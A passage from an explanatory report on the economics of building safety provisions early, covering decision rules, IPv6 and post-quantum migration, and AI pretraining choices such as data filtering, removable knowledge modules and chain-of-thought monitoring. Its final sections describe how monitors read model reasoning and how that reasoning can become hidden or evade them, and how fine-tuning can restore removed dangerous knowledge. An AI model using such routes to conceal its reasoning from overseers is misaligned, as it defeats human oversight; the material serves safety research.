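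The study's biggest limitation for a safety retrofit is that its data stop at delivery, before there is an installed base, so it can't show how much changing one costs. But it does give a developer good reason not to multiply *F* by 100 just because time has passed. A factor of two or three seems more sensible for a small, well-organised product. For a large one, the developer should ask its own engineers what they would have to rebuild.

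Trade articles often go further than Boehm. Electronic Design's *The Case for a Safety-First Foundation in Embodied AI* (2025) describes adding safety to a finished robot as "exponentially more complex" than building it in from the start. The article offers no data, and its author runs a company that sells safety software for robots. A cost grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor with every fixed step, for example doubling with every thousand customers. In the identity-field example, each new customer adds $50, so the cost grows linearly. Even the number of possible pairs grows only with the square of the customer base.

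### Internet protocols that nobody can change alone

The need to coordinate can slow a retrofit even when each unit is cheap to change. Thousands of independent organisations run the internet, for example, and none can order the rest to upgrade.

Networks with different owners use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach, and they choose routes for data based on each other's announcements. Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled*, explain that the internet's designers didn't build it around security. A dishonest operator can divert other people's traffic by announcing an attractive false route. Security researchers favour a cryptographic version of BGP, which makes false routes much harder to forge and easier to trace to the operator responsible. Williams-King and colleagues say that redesigning the architecture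 now would be very expensive. The alternative is to build a secure layer on top, but they warn that security added this way often leaves gaps.

The best figures on the pace of such a change come from IPv6, a newer system of internet addresses. IPv6 isn't a security feature, but adopting it also requires many independent owners to act. The older system, IPv4, has about 4.3 billion addresses, too few for all the devices that now connect. IPv6 has a practically unlimited supply.

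On 28 March 2026, the share of users reaching Google over IPv6 passed half for the first time, at 50.10%, according to Ford (2026), writing for the Internet Society. Google's records begin in 2008, so reaching that point took at least 18 years. Shopifreaks' *Google data shows IPv6 carried 50.1% of internet traffic* (2026) notes that this was a single day's figure, compared with 46.33% a year earlier. The network company Cloudflare puts the share lower, at 40%, and APNIC, the registry that hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, puts it at 43%. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) cautions that adoption is very uneven around the world. If Google's share kept rising by about 3.8 percentage points a year, reaching 100% would take another 13 years.

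ThreatCluster's *IPv6 Traffic Surges to 50% for a Day, Highlighting Adoption Trends* (2026), an automated digest of news reports, attributes the delay to two causes. IPv6 offers few attractive features that IPv4 lacks, and network address translation, a workaround that lets many devices share one IPv4 address, removed much of the urgency. An agent platform could meet the same resistance, because customers who already manage with one shared login for all their agents will see little reason to adopt an identity field.

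### Why few want to go first

Suppose the identity field is worth $1,000 to a customer once all the organisations it deals with use it, and proportionally less when only some do. Adding the field costs the customer $400. If 10% of those organisations use it, the customer would pay $400 for a benefit of $100, so it waits. Adding the field is worth the cost only once more than 40% of them use it. Every customer would be $600 better off if they all added it together, but while adoption is below 40%, each does better by waiting.

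In practice, a few customers will move early because they care more about security or can make the change cheaply. But even substantial adoption may protect few exchanges. If both sides of an exchange need the field and half of all organisations have it, only a quarter of exchanges between randomly chosen organisations are covered. Coverage is even lower for a feature that needs every network along a route to take part. If half of all networks take part, the chance that all four networks on a four-network route do is about 6%. The move to encryption that quantum computers can't break has a similar difficulty, since both ends of a connection must support it.

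The last customers to add the identity field also delay everyone's protection. While many legitimate messages lack the field, the platform has to accept messages without it, so an attacker can leave it out. If 90% of the 100,000 integrations have the field, refusing the old format would cut off the other 10,000. The company may therefore have paid most of the retrofit's cost while most of the harm in *H* remains possible.

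A platform owner has options that the internet's operators lack. It can set a date after which it refuses the old format. It can make the field useful to each customer regardless of whether others adopt it, for example by providing a separate bill for each agent, so that early adopters benefit immediately. It can also add the field while it has only 50 customers and can call them all within a week. If it adds the field later, it should count the lead time up to the day it can refuse old messages, which may come years after the new field first works.

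## Deciding whether to build now, build only the provision, or wait

Adding an identity field to an agent platform takes the least work while the platform has 50 customers, but at that stage its developers can't know whether they will ever need one. They have to weigh a small amount of work now against a larger amount they might have to do later. The rule below compares the two on average, across futures where the field is needed and futures where it isn't. The rule is an illustration rather than an established formula, and its numbers are made up.

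### The decision rule

The rule uses *L*, the cost of a retrofit, and *H*, the expected harm while the safeguard is missing. It also has five new inputs:

- *c*: the cost of building the provision now
- *k*: the carrying cost while nobody uses it
- *p*: the chance that the need arises
- *q*: the chance that the provision, as built, fits the need
- *a*: the cost of activation

If the company waits, it pays nothing unless the need arises. If the need does arise, the company pays for the retrofit and the harm happens in the meantime. The expected cost of waiting is:

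*p(L + H)*

If the company builds early, it pays *c + k* whatever happens. When the need arises and the provision fits, it also pays *a*. When the need arises and the provision doesn't fit, the company has to retrofit anyway, so it faces *L + H* on top of what it has already spent. The expected cost of building early is:

*c + k + p[q·a + (1 − q)(L + H)]*

Building early is worthwhile if the second cost is lower than the first. Subtracting *p(1 − q)(L + H)* from both and rearranging gives:

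*c + k < p·q·(L + H − a)*

The left side is what the company spends for certain. The right side is the saving from a provision that works, multiplied by the chance that the company both needs it and guessed right.

Suppose the agent platform is still small but expects to have 100,000 integrations by the time it might need to revoke agents' identities. At 2,000 new integrations a month, that is a little over four years away. Designing the field and helping current customers adopt it costs $1 million (*c*). Testing and documenting an unused field costs $0.5 million (*k*), and building the revocation service later would cost $1 million (*a*). The retrofit would cost $10 million (*L*), as estimated earlier for 100,000 integrations, and the expected harm is $2 million (*H*). The company puts the chance of needing the field at 40% (*p*). In millions of dollars:

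1 + 0.5 < 0.4 × *q* × (10 + 2 − 1)

1.5 < 4.4*q*

Building the field pays if *q* is above about 0.34.

The company could also build the whole safeguard now, spending the $1 million for activation immediately and perhaps another $1 million to run a revocation service that nobody needs yet. The table gives the expected cost of each choice, in millions of dollars, for a good and a poor chance of fit.

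| Choice | *q* = 0.6 | *q* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Build the whole safeguard now | 5.42 | 7.10 |
| Build only the provision | 3.66 | 5.20 |
| Wait | 4.80 | 4.80 |

With *q* at 0.6, building only the provision saves $1.14 million compared with waiting. With *q* at 0.25, it costs $0.4 million more than waiting. Building the whole safeguard now is the most expensive choice in both columns because the company would pay $2 million more at the start to avoid a later $1 million expense that may never arise.

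These figures assume that activation is quick enough to prevent the harm. If agents could do a lot of damage while the company was setting up the revocation service, the case for building the whole safeguard now would be stronger. At *q* = 0.6, that would be the better choice only if the expected damage during activation exceeded about $7.3 million, far more than the $2 million expected during an entire retrofit. If the danger is already present, though, the safeguard would not sit idle, so the company would save nothing by delaying it and should build it now.

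Engineers can estimate *c*, *k*, *a* and *L* reasonably well, but *p*, *q* and *H* are guesses. The $2 million for *H* is close to the earlier figure for 10,000 integrations. If *H* is instead $18 million, the earlier figure for 100,000 integrations, the company should build the field even if its chance of fitting is only 0.14.

Timing, however, can weaken the case for building early. The company would pay for the retrofit in about four years, and businesses usually value later money less. At a discount rate of 12% a year, a saving of $11 million in four years is worth about $7 million today, which raises the required *q* from 0.34 to about 0.54. The company may reasonably discount its own engineering costs, but it is harder to justify discounting harm to outsiders just because it happens later.

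The rule also treats fit as all or nothing. An identity field that only partly matches the forecast might still be useful, like the George Washington Bridge's towers, and could cut the cost of a retrofit. But the company may have to pay to remove a field that turns out to be wrong.

### What flexibility was worth in a car park

The identity-field example uses a single guess for each input. For the car park with strong columns, de Neufville and colleagues instead simulated 2,000 possible futures and calculated how each design would perform in them.

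Their car park serves a shopping centre, with room for 200 cars on each level. The forecast is for 750 cars at opening and another 750 each decade. If the forecast were certain, the best design would have six levels and a net present value of $6.24 million. That is the value today of all its future income minus all its costs, again discounted at 12% a year.

Demand in the simulation could differ from the forecast by 50% in either direction, and its growth varied from year to year. With this variation, the six-level design averaged only $2.87 million. The owner had paid for floors that sat empty when demand was low, and the building couldn't earn more once it was full, so the good years didn't make up for the bad ones.

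The flexible design starts with four levels, on footings and columns strong enough to hold more. The extra strength adds 5% to the initial construction cost, which works out at about $0.7 million. The owner adds a level whenever demand has exceeded capacity for two years in a row. The published results, in millions of dollars, were:

| Result | Six levels, fixed | Four levels, expandable |
|---|---|---|
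| Initial construction | 22.74 | 14.48 |
| Average value | 2.87 | 5.12 |
| Near the worst outcome | −24.68 | −12.62 |
| Near the best outcome | 13.78 | 14.80 |

De Neufville and colleagues value the option at $2.25 million, the difference between the two averages. Only part of this gain comes from the strong columns, because the owner also saves money by building two fewer levels at the start. A fixed building with five levels averaged $2.94 million, slightly more than one with six. But a small building never makes much profit unless it can be expanded, which the strong columns allow.

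A car park is a favourable case for flexibility. The owner can count the cars each year and see well in advance when more space will be needed. An extra floor will almost certainly meet that need, and if it is a year late, some drivers park elsewhere. In the decision rule, *q* is therefore close to 1 and *H* is close to zero. An AI developer can't assume either, so it shouldn't expect the same return.

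A developer can still use the method. If it plans only for the average future, it may choose a design that does badly in most of the futures that could occur. Simulating many futures also shows how bad the worst ones are. The flexible car park roughly halves the largest losses, and for a safety provision this may matter more than the improvement in the average outcome.

### When waiting brings information

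The car park's owner pays for the columns at once but puts off building the upper floors. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the case, adding levels as needed defers their cost and may avoid it altogether. The delay is useful because the owner can use each year's count of cars to help predict the next year's.

Economists have a general argument for this kind of delay. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), treat the chance to wait as something valuable that a company gives up when it makes an irreversible investment. Such an investment can be a mistake even if its expected return is higher than its cost, because the company might have done better by waiting to learn more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a related argument in 1974 about developing wild land. Development can't be undone, so people who expect to learn more about what the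 land is worth have an additional reason to preserve it for now and decide later.

Waiting brings some kinds of information but not others. In an example from *Real Options Analysis*, a company with a two-year right to develop a gas field can learn about the price of gas by watching the market, but it has to pay for geological tests and drilling to learn how much gas is in the ground. An agent platform that wants to know whether its identity field will suit customers is closer to the second case. Testing a draft with 20 customers for a month would probably teach it more than watching the market for a year.

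The information gained by waiting must also be worth at least what the delay costs. Suppose an industry group will publish a draft standard for identity fields in six months, and following it would raise *q* from 0.6 to 0.9. During the delay, the platform gains 12,000 integrations without the field, which will cost $0.6 million to update. There is a 5% chance that the need arises before the standard is published and a 35% chance that it arises afterwards. For simplicity, *L* stays at $10 million.

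The delayed field then saves an expected 0.35 × 0.9 × $11 million, or about $3.5 million. It costs about $2 million, allowing for the 5% of cases in which the company never gets to build it. The company gains about $1.5 million, compared with $1.14 million if it builds today, so it should wait for the standard.

That result is easy to reverse. If the standard would raise *q* only to 0.75, waiting gains only $0.9 million, so the company should build now. It should also build now if the standard is as good as hoped but the chance of needing the field within six months is 15% rather than 5%, because waiting then gains only about $0.7 million.

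De Neufville and colleagues recommend investing early to keep an option open, while Dixit and Pindyck's argument supports waiting for the same reason. Which advice applies depends on which mistake the developer can't undo. With a log, that mistake is starting late. With a message format, it may be publishing a bad one that customers then build on, which is a reason to wait. An identity field has both risks because each month of waiting adds integrations without the field, but a hasty design could spread just as widely.

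The platform can often avoid this conflict by splitting the provision. It can publish a message format now with a version number and an empty field reserved for identity, then decide what goes in the field once the standard appears. Like the columns, the reserved field is much easier to include at the start than to add later. Customers' programs may still mishandle a field that has always been empty, so the platform should send test values through it.

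### Mosca's inequality

The decision rule helps a developer decide whether to build a provision, but not when to start. Cryptographers planning for quantum computers use a simple test to decide when to start.

Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any useful time. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve some of them, though nobody has yet shown that they have one. *Post-quantum cryptography* uses different problems, which experts believe would be too hard for both kinds of computer. Organisations can't wait until the first such machine appears to switch. The US Office of Management and Budget's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024) explains that an attacker can copy encrypted data today, store it and decrypt it once the machine exists.

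Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems meant to keep secrets for a long time should therefore move to new encryption sooner than others. Utimaco's *What is the Mosca-theorem?* gives his test as:

*X + Y > Z*

*X* is how long the data must stay secret, *Y* is how long the migration takes, and *Z* is the time until a quantum computer can break the old encryption. If *X* + *Y* > *Z*, some data will become readable while it still needs to be secret.

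For example, suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 10 years, needs 5 years to migrate to new encryption, and expects a machine to be able to break its old encryption in 12 years. It will send its last message with the old encryption in year 5, and that message must stay secret until year 15. An attacker who copied it can read it in year 12. To avoid this, the hospital would have had to start migrating three years ago.

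*Y* and *Z* are both uncertain. Past changes of encryption were simpler but still took more than a decade, according to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses*. The US Government Accountability Office's *Quantum Computing* (2026) reports that most industry experts expect a machine that can break current encryption, possibly as soon as the 2030s, but that their estimates vary widely.

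Governments and companies have recently brought their deadlines forward. In 2022, the US government's goal was to remove as much of the risk as feasible by 2035. The main dates are now:

- **2027:** New commercial products for US national security systems must support quantum-resistant encryption, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO*.
- **2029:** Google aims to finish its own migration. King (2026), in *From urgency to action*, dates the company's change of deadline to March 2026.
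- **End of 2030:** Civilian federal agencies must use post-quantum methods to set up encryption keys in their most important systems. This date comes from the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of 22 June, which also calls for a rule holding certain contractors to the same date.
- **End of 2031:** The same agency systems must use post-quantum digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or a software update.
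- **2035:** Agencies should finish migrating their remaining systems, under a memorandum by the budget office's director, Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

In late October 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, added guidance on which systems agencies should move first (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*).

Mosca's inequality can be used to check the new dates. At the end of 2026, an agency that finishes on 31 December 2030 has a *Y* of four years. If its data must stay secret for ten years, the data is safe only if no attacker has the machine before the end of 2040. GAO mentions experts who predict one within 10 to 20 years, roughly between 2036 and 2046. An agency could therefore meet its deadline and still have some secrets exposed. Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the Department of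 Energy, called the 2031 deadline "too late. Way too late" in FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*.

The later date for signatures is easier to defend. An attacker can't use a future quantum computer to tamper with a software update that devices have already verified and installed, so for most signatures *X* is close to zero.

### The price of encryption that can't be changed

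The federal migration is also a rare case of a very large retrofit with an official cost estimate. OMB's report estimates about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, in 2024 dollars. This covers priority systems but excludes national security systems, which have separate estimates. A significant part of the money would go to replacing systems that can't accept new encryption, including some with the old methods built into their hardware. OMB doesn't say how much the government would have saved by buying more adaptable systems from the start.

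OMB acknowledges that the estimate is rough, and it hasn't improved much. MeriTalk's *GAO*, a news report on the October 2026 audit, says that none of the 24 agencies reviewed had fully worked out how much money it needed. Twenty-one had produced figures they admitted were not fully accurate, and the other three had produced none.

Vought wants agencies to avoid this kind of cost in future. His memorandum requires systems to have *cryptographic agility*, which means that an organisation can change its encryption with little disruption. For example, administrators should be able to choose the encryption method in a settings file, without waiting for a new version of the software. Where possible, message formats should also include fields that let two systems agree on a method.

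Cryptographic agility is an architectural provision and a good candidate under the decision rule. Researchers will probably find weaknesses in some current method, so *p* is high. The provision doesn't depend on guessing which method will replace that method, so *q* should be high too, although one new method produces signatures of tens of kilobytes, and an old message format may not have room for them. Agility also creates a new risk, since an attacker may trick two systems into agreeing on a weak method. Vought's memorandum therefore asks for devices that administrators can set to refuse weak methods.

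### Using the inequality for safety provisions

Mosca's inequality is about encryption, but it can be adapted to safety provisions. In this adaptation, which is not Mosca's own, *X* is how long units without the feature stay in use, *Y* is the time until every new unit has the feature, and *Z* is the time until the feature is needed. If *X + Y* is greater than *Z*, some units will still lack the feature when somebody needs it. The maker of a program can't recall copies sold without an updater, just as a sender can't recall messages sent with the old encryption.

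The developer whose office agent runs on customers' computers needs two months to build a signed updater, and customers keep an old copy for up to 18 months. If the developer expects a serious flaw to appear in 12 months, *X + Y* is 20 months and it is already eight months late. It should start anyway, because every copy it ships with the updater is one fewer that it can't update when the flaw appears. For a feature inside a chip, both *X* and *Y* can be several years.

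For logs, *X* is how far back the records must go. The log for tracing agents takes three months to build and another six to fill, so if a law will require it, the developer has to start nine months before the law takes effect. If the developer starts only seven months before, it will have four months of records on the day the law takes effect.

An AI developer can sometimes change *Z*, which a hospital waiting for quantum computers can't do. If the need will arise when the developer releases a more capable model, the developer can delay the release until the provision is ready. The delay may be expensive, and it doesn't help if a competitor's model creates the same danger.

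Because *Z* is uncertain, the developer also has to decide how much risk of being late it will accept. If a safeguard has a lead time of nine months and there is a 10% chance that it will be needed sooner, the developer faces a 10% chance of being unprotected even if work starts today. That chance grows with each month of delay.

### The objection that the probabilities are invented

Nobody can measure the chance that a platform will need revocable identities, and writing it down as 0.4 may only make a hunch look like a finding. Even experts' odds are hard to check. Utimaco quotes Mosca as giving, in April 2015, a 1 in 7 chance that quantum computers would break some fundamental encryption by 2026, and a 1 in 2 chance by 2031. No such machine was known to exist in November 2026, but that was the more likely outcome under his odds, so it is little evidence of whether they were good. The car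 park's results also depend on assumptions about how far demand might differ from the forecast.

A developer can avoid some of this difficulty by calculating a break-even value. In the identity-field example, the company should build if *p × q* is more than 1.5 ÷ 11, or about 0.14. Its staff only have to judge whether there is more than about a one-in-seven chance that the need will arise and the field will fit it.

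Trying a range of values shows how much the other guesses matter. If the platform stays at 10,000 integrations, *L* is $5.5 million and the break-even value rises to 0.23. If 5% of 100,000 integrations are very hard to update, *L* is $19.75 million and the break-even value falls to 0.07. In all these cases, the company should build if its staff estimate *p × q* at between 0.3 and 0.5, and wait if they estimate it below 0.05. If their estimates fall between 0.07 and 0.23, the choice depends on the other guesses, and the company would do better to test the design with customers or look for a cheaper version, such as a reserved field.

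An engineer who wants the feature can still choose a range that supports it, so the company should collect estimates before telling anyone the break-even value. The method also can't help with a need that nobody has thought of.

### The objection that a severe enough harm justifies anything

Suppose someone claims that a missing safeguard could lead to a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. With that figure as *H*, a $1.5 million provision is worth building when *p × q* is above 1.5 in a million. Almost any provision that someone could link to a catastrophe would meet that threshold, and the developer would have no way to choose between them.

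The developer can start by setting *H* to zero. With *q* at 0.6, the identity field still passes, because it costs $1.5 million and saves an expected $2.16 million in retrofit costs. The developer can build it without settling any argument about catastrophes. With *q* at 0.25, the field passes only if *H* is above $6 million. The developer can discuss whether a $6 million harm is plausible, perhaps by looking at past incidents, which is a much easier question.

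This doesn't work for a provision meant only to prevent a catastrophe, because the retrofit cost is tiny next to the harm. For these provisions, the developer can set a fixed budget and compare how much each one reduces the chance of the catastrophe per dollar. Suppose one provision costs $2 million and lowers the chance by 2 in 10,000, while another costs $5 million and lowers it by 3 in 10,000. The developer should start with the $2 million provision because it reduces the chance more per dollar. This choice doesn't require agreement on *H*, which is the same for both.

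The two reductions are still guesses, and the comparison doesn't determine how large the budget should be. A company that would bear only a small part of the harm will probably set the budget too low. Budgets also tend to grow only after something has gone wrong. In the briefing covered by MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses*, Ari Schwartz, a cybersecurity specialist at the law firm Venable, warned congressional staff that "we lose" if the government waits for an incident before paying for post-quantum encryption, because attackers will already have the data.

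### The objection that many small provisions add up

The identity field costs $1.5 million, but forty similar provisions would cost $60 million. With *p* at 0.4 and *q* at 0.6, the company would expect never to need 24 of them and to use about 10 as built. The savings from those ten could still pay for the rest, but the rule works only if each provision's costs and savings are independent of the others', and with forty provisions they won't be. Every unused feature makes the software harder to change, as Fowler warned, so the fortieth provision will probably have a higher carrying cost than the first.

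A fixed budget helps here too. Suppose a developer has $3 million and four candidates that all pass the decision rule. The figures below are illustrative and in millions of dollars. The expected saving is *p·q·(L + H − a)*.

| Provision | Cost (*c + k*) | Expected saving | Saving per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed updates | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Log for tracing agents | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Identity field | 1.5 | 2.64 | 1.8 |
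| Ability to train offline | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The developer can afford the first three. It leaves out offline training for now, even though building it would save more than it costs.

The table may overstate the savings, because the log and the identity field both help find an agent that has done harm. Once the developer has the log, the identity field may save only $1.4 million, which is less than its cost. The developer should recalculate the remaining savings after each choice and check which provisions it could still add next year. If it is about to publish its message format, it may be right to pay for a reserved identity field before a provision that saves more per dollar but can wait.

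## Choices made before and during model training

A developer can add some safety provisions later, but others have to be in place while it trains the model. Training a large language model has two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. In *post-training*, the developer adjusts the model so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. Much of post-training is *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples.

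By the end of pretraining, the developer has largely settled what knowledge the model contains, which weights store it, and how much of the model's reasoning people will be able to read. Changing any of these later can require retraining the model from scratch.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model can't easily help with a subject it has never read about. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on either ordinary or filtered text. Their filter first searches every document for terms linked to biological threats, and more than 90% contain too few to need further review. A small AI classifier then reads the rest and removes those it judges dangerous. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed everything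 the search had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

The filtered models did no better than guessing on the harder of two tests of this knowledge, and they lost no measurable ability in other subjects. When the researchers tried to teach the missing knowledge back by fine-tuning, the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustment to the weights) and about 300 million tokens. That was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. One of those later safeguards, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics. Even fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text quickly stopped it from working, but had no such effect on the filtered models.

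Each attempt to restore the knowledge took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, so nobody knows how well the models would resist attempts that used much more computing power. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in the prompt.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller effect at Anthropic. The filter, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, reduced accuracy on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. It caused no significant loss on any of the harmless tests. The two teams used different models and tests, so their results don't show which filter is better.

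Chen and colleagues also found it hard to choose a filter. Their most accurate classifier used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run on the whole collection. A much smaller classifier did almost as well, so they used it and tried the expensive one as a second check. The second check made the filter worse, slightly raising the model's score on harmful knowledge. They suspect that the AI-written documents they had used to compare classifiers didn't resemble real training data. If so, a developer can't judge a filter properly until it has trained a model on the filtered data, which adds to the early cost.

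Filtering training data may work better as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) studies filtering that removes individual tokens rather than whole documents. It reports that a model with 1.8 billion weights would need about 7,000 times as much computing to learn medicine from the filtered data as from the unfiltered data, and that the effect was weaker in smaller models.

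Suppose pretraining costs $50 million. The filter costs 1% of that, or $0.5 million, while adding it later by training again costs another $50 million. Under the decision rule, even without counting harm, the filter is worth building if there is more than about a 1% chance that the developer will need it and that it will remove the right material.

This comparison assumes that the developer would otherwise retrain the model immediately. A developer that replaces its models every year could instead filter the data for its next model, again for $0.5 million. If it hosts the old model itself, the main drawback of waiting is the harm that model could cause before the developer replaces it.

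### When in pretraining to begin

Safety measures need not start at the beginning of pretraining. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. Besides removing harmful text, they rewrote some of it to explain why the behaviour was dangerous, turned the worst of it into examples of refusals, and in some versions tagged harmful passages with a marker. They gave one model this material from the start. They trained two others on only safe text until 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining, then introduced the material, and trained a fourth on only safe text throughout.

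With ordinary text generation, models that began at 20% or 60% were usually the least likely to comply with harmful requests. After harmless fine-tuning on mathematics, the 20% start did best. But starting at the beginning worked best with a special generation method that discards drafts when the model predicts that the harmful-content marker is about to appear. This method depends on a strong learned link between the marker and harmful text, and an early start gives the model more training on that link.

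Before any post-training, the model trained only on safe text was the most likely to comply with harmful requests. This finding is compatible with *Deep Ignorance* because O'Brien and colleagues measured their models' knowledge, while Sam and colleagues measured whether theirs would attempt the requests, which a model can do even without the relevant knowledge.

Introducing the safety material early didn't appear to make the models less capable. Average scores on standard tests were 37.2% for the earliest start, 36.7% for the 20% start and 35.6% for the 60% start. However, the models are small, and those that started earlier also saw more of the safety material. Sam and colleagues point out that more of this material didn't consistently make a model safer, so quantity alone can't explain the results.

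A developer that is unsure when to introduce safety material can save copies of the model during pretraining. If it later decides that the material should have started at the 20% mark, it can return to the copy saved there and repeat 80% of the training instead of all of it. Storing the copies costs very little compared with the training they could help avoid.

### Keeping knowledge where the developer can remove it

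Filtering produces one model with a fixed set of knowledge, but a developer may want to decide later what to remove, or to give a vaccine laboratory access to knowledge withheld from the public.

Researchers first planned for later deletion by dividing up the training data. *Machine Unlearning*, by Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues, introduced SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. With this method, a developer might split its data into ten parts, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' answers by a vote. To delete one person's record, the developer retrains only the model trained on that record, which takes about a tenth of the work of retraining all ten. It can reduce the work further by restarting from a copy of that model saved just before the record was first used.

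Each SISA model learns from only a tenth of the data, so the combined answers tend to be less accurate than those of one model trained on everything, and the loss of accuracy usually grows with the number of parts. SISA is also better suited to removing a single record than a whole subject. If documents about virology appear in all ten parts, the developer has to retrain all ten models to remove them.

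A newer method, gradient routing, reserves a group of the model's weights for a chosen subject. For each piece of text, the training software calculates a *gradient*, which shows how changing each weight would affect the model's predictions. Normally, the software can then adjust any weight, but with gradient routing, text on the chosen subject changes only the reserved group. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero, which removes most of the model's knowledge of the subject.

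*Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a test in which researchers routed learning from 20 virology-related tokens to reserved weights in a 0.7-billion-weight model. They then removed the reserved weights, retrained the model on virology, and measured its *loss*, or error in predicting text. Loss was still 0.182 higher on text related to biological weapons, but only 0.032 higher on general text, where the increase is an unwanted side effect.

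Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method in work for Anthropic's fellowship programme. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and confined biology to a small reserved part of each layer. The penalty was equivalent to 5% more computing in one comparison and 6% in another. They then removed the biology and counted the steps of fine-tuning needed to bring it back:

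| Method | When the developer applies it | Steps to restore biology |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model | After training | 50 |
| Filter out biology articles | Before training | 325 |
| Filter out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | Before training | 350 |
| Confine biology to reserved weights, then remove them | During training | 350 |

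Reserved weights lasted seven times as long as the late method, but no longer than the strict filter. Their main advantage is that they tolerate mistakes in labelling. In a separate experiment with children's stories in English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish after leaving 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. The model ended up with about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled total. Once labelled text has begun to concentrate Spanish in the reserved weights, unlabelled Spanish mostly changes the same weights. With a filter, the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

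*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. The researchers added one removable module each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. The developer can keep or delete each module, so one training run produces 16 possible versions of the model. In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, according to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. The researchers found no loss of general ability from removing modules.

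If pretraining costs $50 million, a 6% penalty adds $3 million, six times the cost of the filter. A developer that needs only one version of the model should probably choose the filter. If it wants one version with virology and one without, filtering requires a second training run, which costs another $50 million.

Modules let the developer decide later whether to remove knowledge of a subject, but only if it picked that subject before training. If the danger is in a fifth subject, the four modules won't help. The full model also still contains the dangerous knowledge, so the developer has to protect it from theft, whereas a properly filtered model contains much less of that knowledge.

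The method is not ready to rely on. Anthropic hasn't used it in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. The tests measured how well the models predicted text rather than their performance on real tasks. Some dangerous abilities may also be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate. Finding security flaws in software, for example, draws on much of what makes a model good at programming.

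### Whether people can read the reasoning

Before answering a hard question, a reasoning model writes out its working, called a *chain of thought*. A monitor, usually another AI system, can read this text and flag signs that the model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why current models must write out some of their reasoning.

Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which pass information upward through a stack of layers. Information can't return from a higher layer to a lower one unless the model writes a token and then reads it back. A long calculation in which each step depends on the last must therefore pass through the written text, much as most people need paper for long division. The text is usually readable because the model learned from human writing.

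Reading a model's written reasoning is only a partial safeguard. A model can do short pieces of reasoning without writing them down, and some harmful actions may need no more than that. Training can also make the written reasoning less readable, for example if the developer rewards the model for reasoning that looks harmless.

A different design could let a model reason without writing out its steps. Researchers call one such design *recurrent depth* or a *looped Transformer*. According to Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, it passes information through the same group of layers several times without writing anything between passes. The intermediate results are lists of numbers that people can't read, so a monitor can see less as the model does more of its reasoning this way.

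For this reason, Korbak and colleagues ask developers to consider monitoring when they choose an architecture. They also say that a developer that releases a model without readable reasoning should explain the decision in its system card, the safety report published with a model. But they think a developer could justify training the reasoning directly if this made a model much better behaved and only slightly harder to monitor.

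Keeping a model's reasoning readable may be expensive. Kahn reports studies in which looped Transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing. Suppose a developer spends $400 million a year on running a model, and a looped design would halve the bill. Rejecting that design to keep the reasoning readable would cost $200 million a year for as long as the model is in use, compared with a one-time cost of $0.5 million for the filter in the earlier example. Competitors that accept unreadable reasoning could also charge less, so a developer may find it hard to be the only one that rejects looped designs.

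Restoring readable reasoning later could mean training a new model with a different architecture. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests instead training a second model to translate the hidden reasoning into text. The developer would need evidence that the translation is accurate, but would have no readable original to compare it with.

A cheaper precaution is to measure how readable the model's reasoning is throughout training. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having an ordinary AI model score whether a reader can follow the reasoning and whether it covers the steps needed to reach the answer. If the scores fall, Korbak and colleagues recommend returning to an earlier saved copy of the model.

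### What OpenAI reported for Astra

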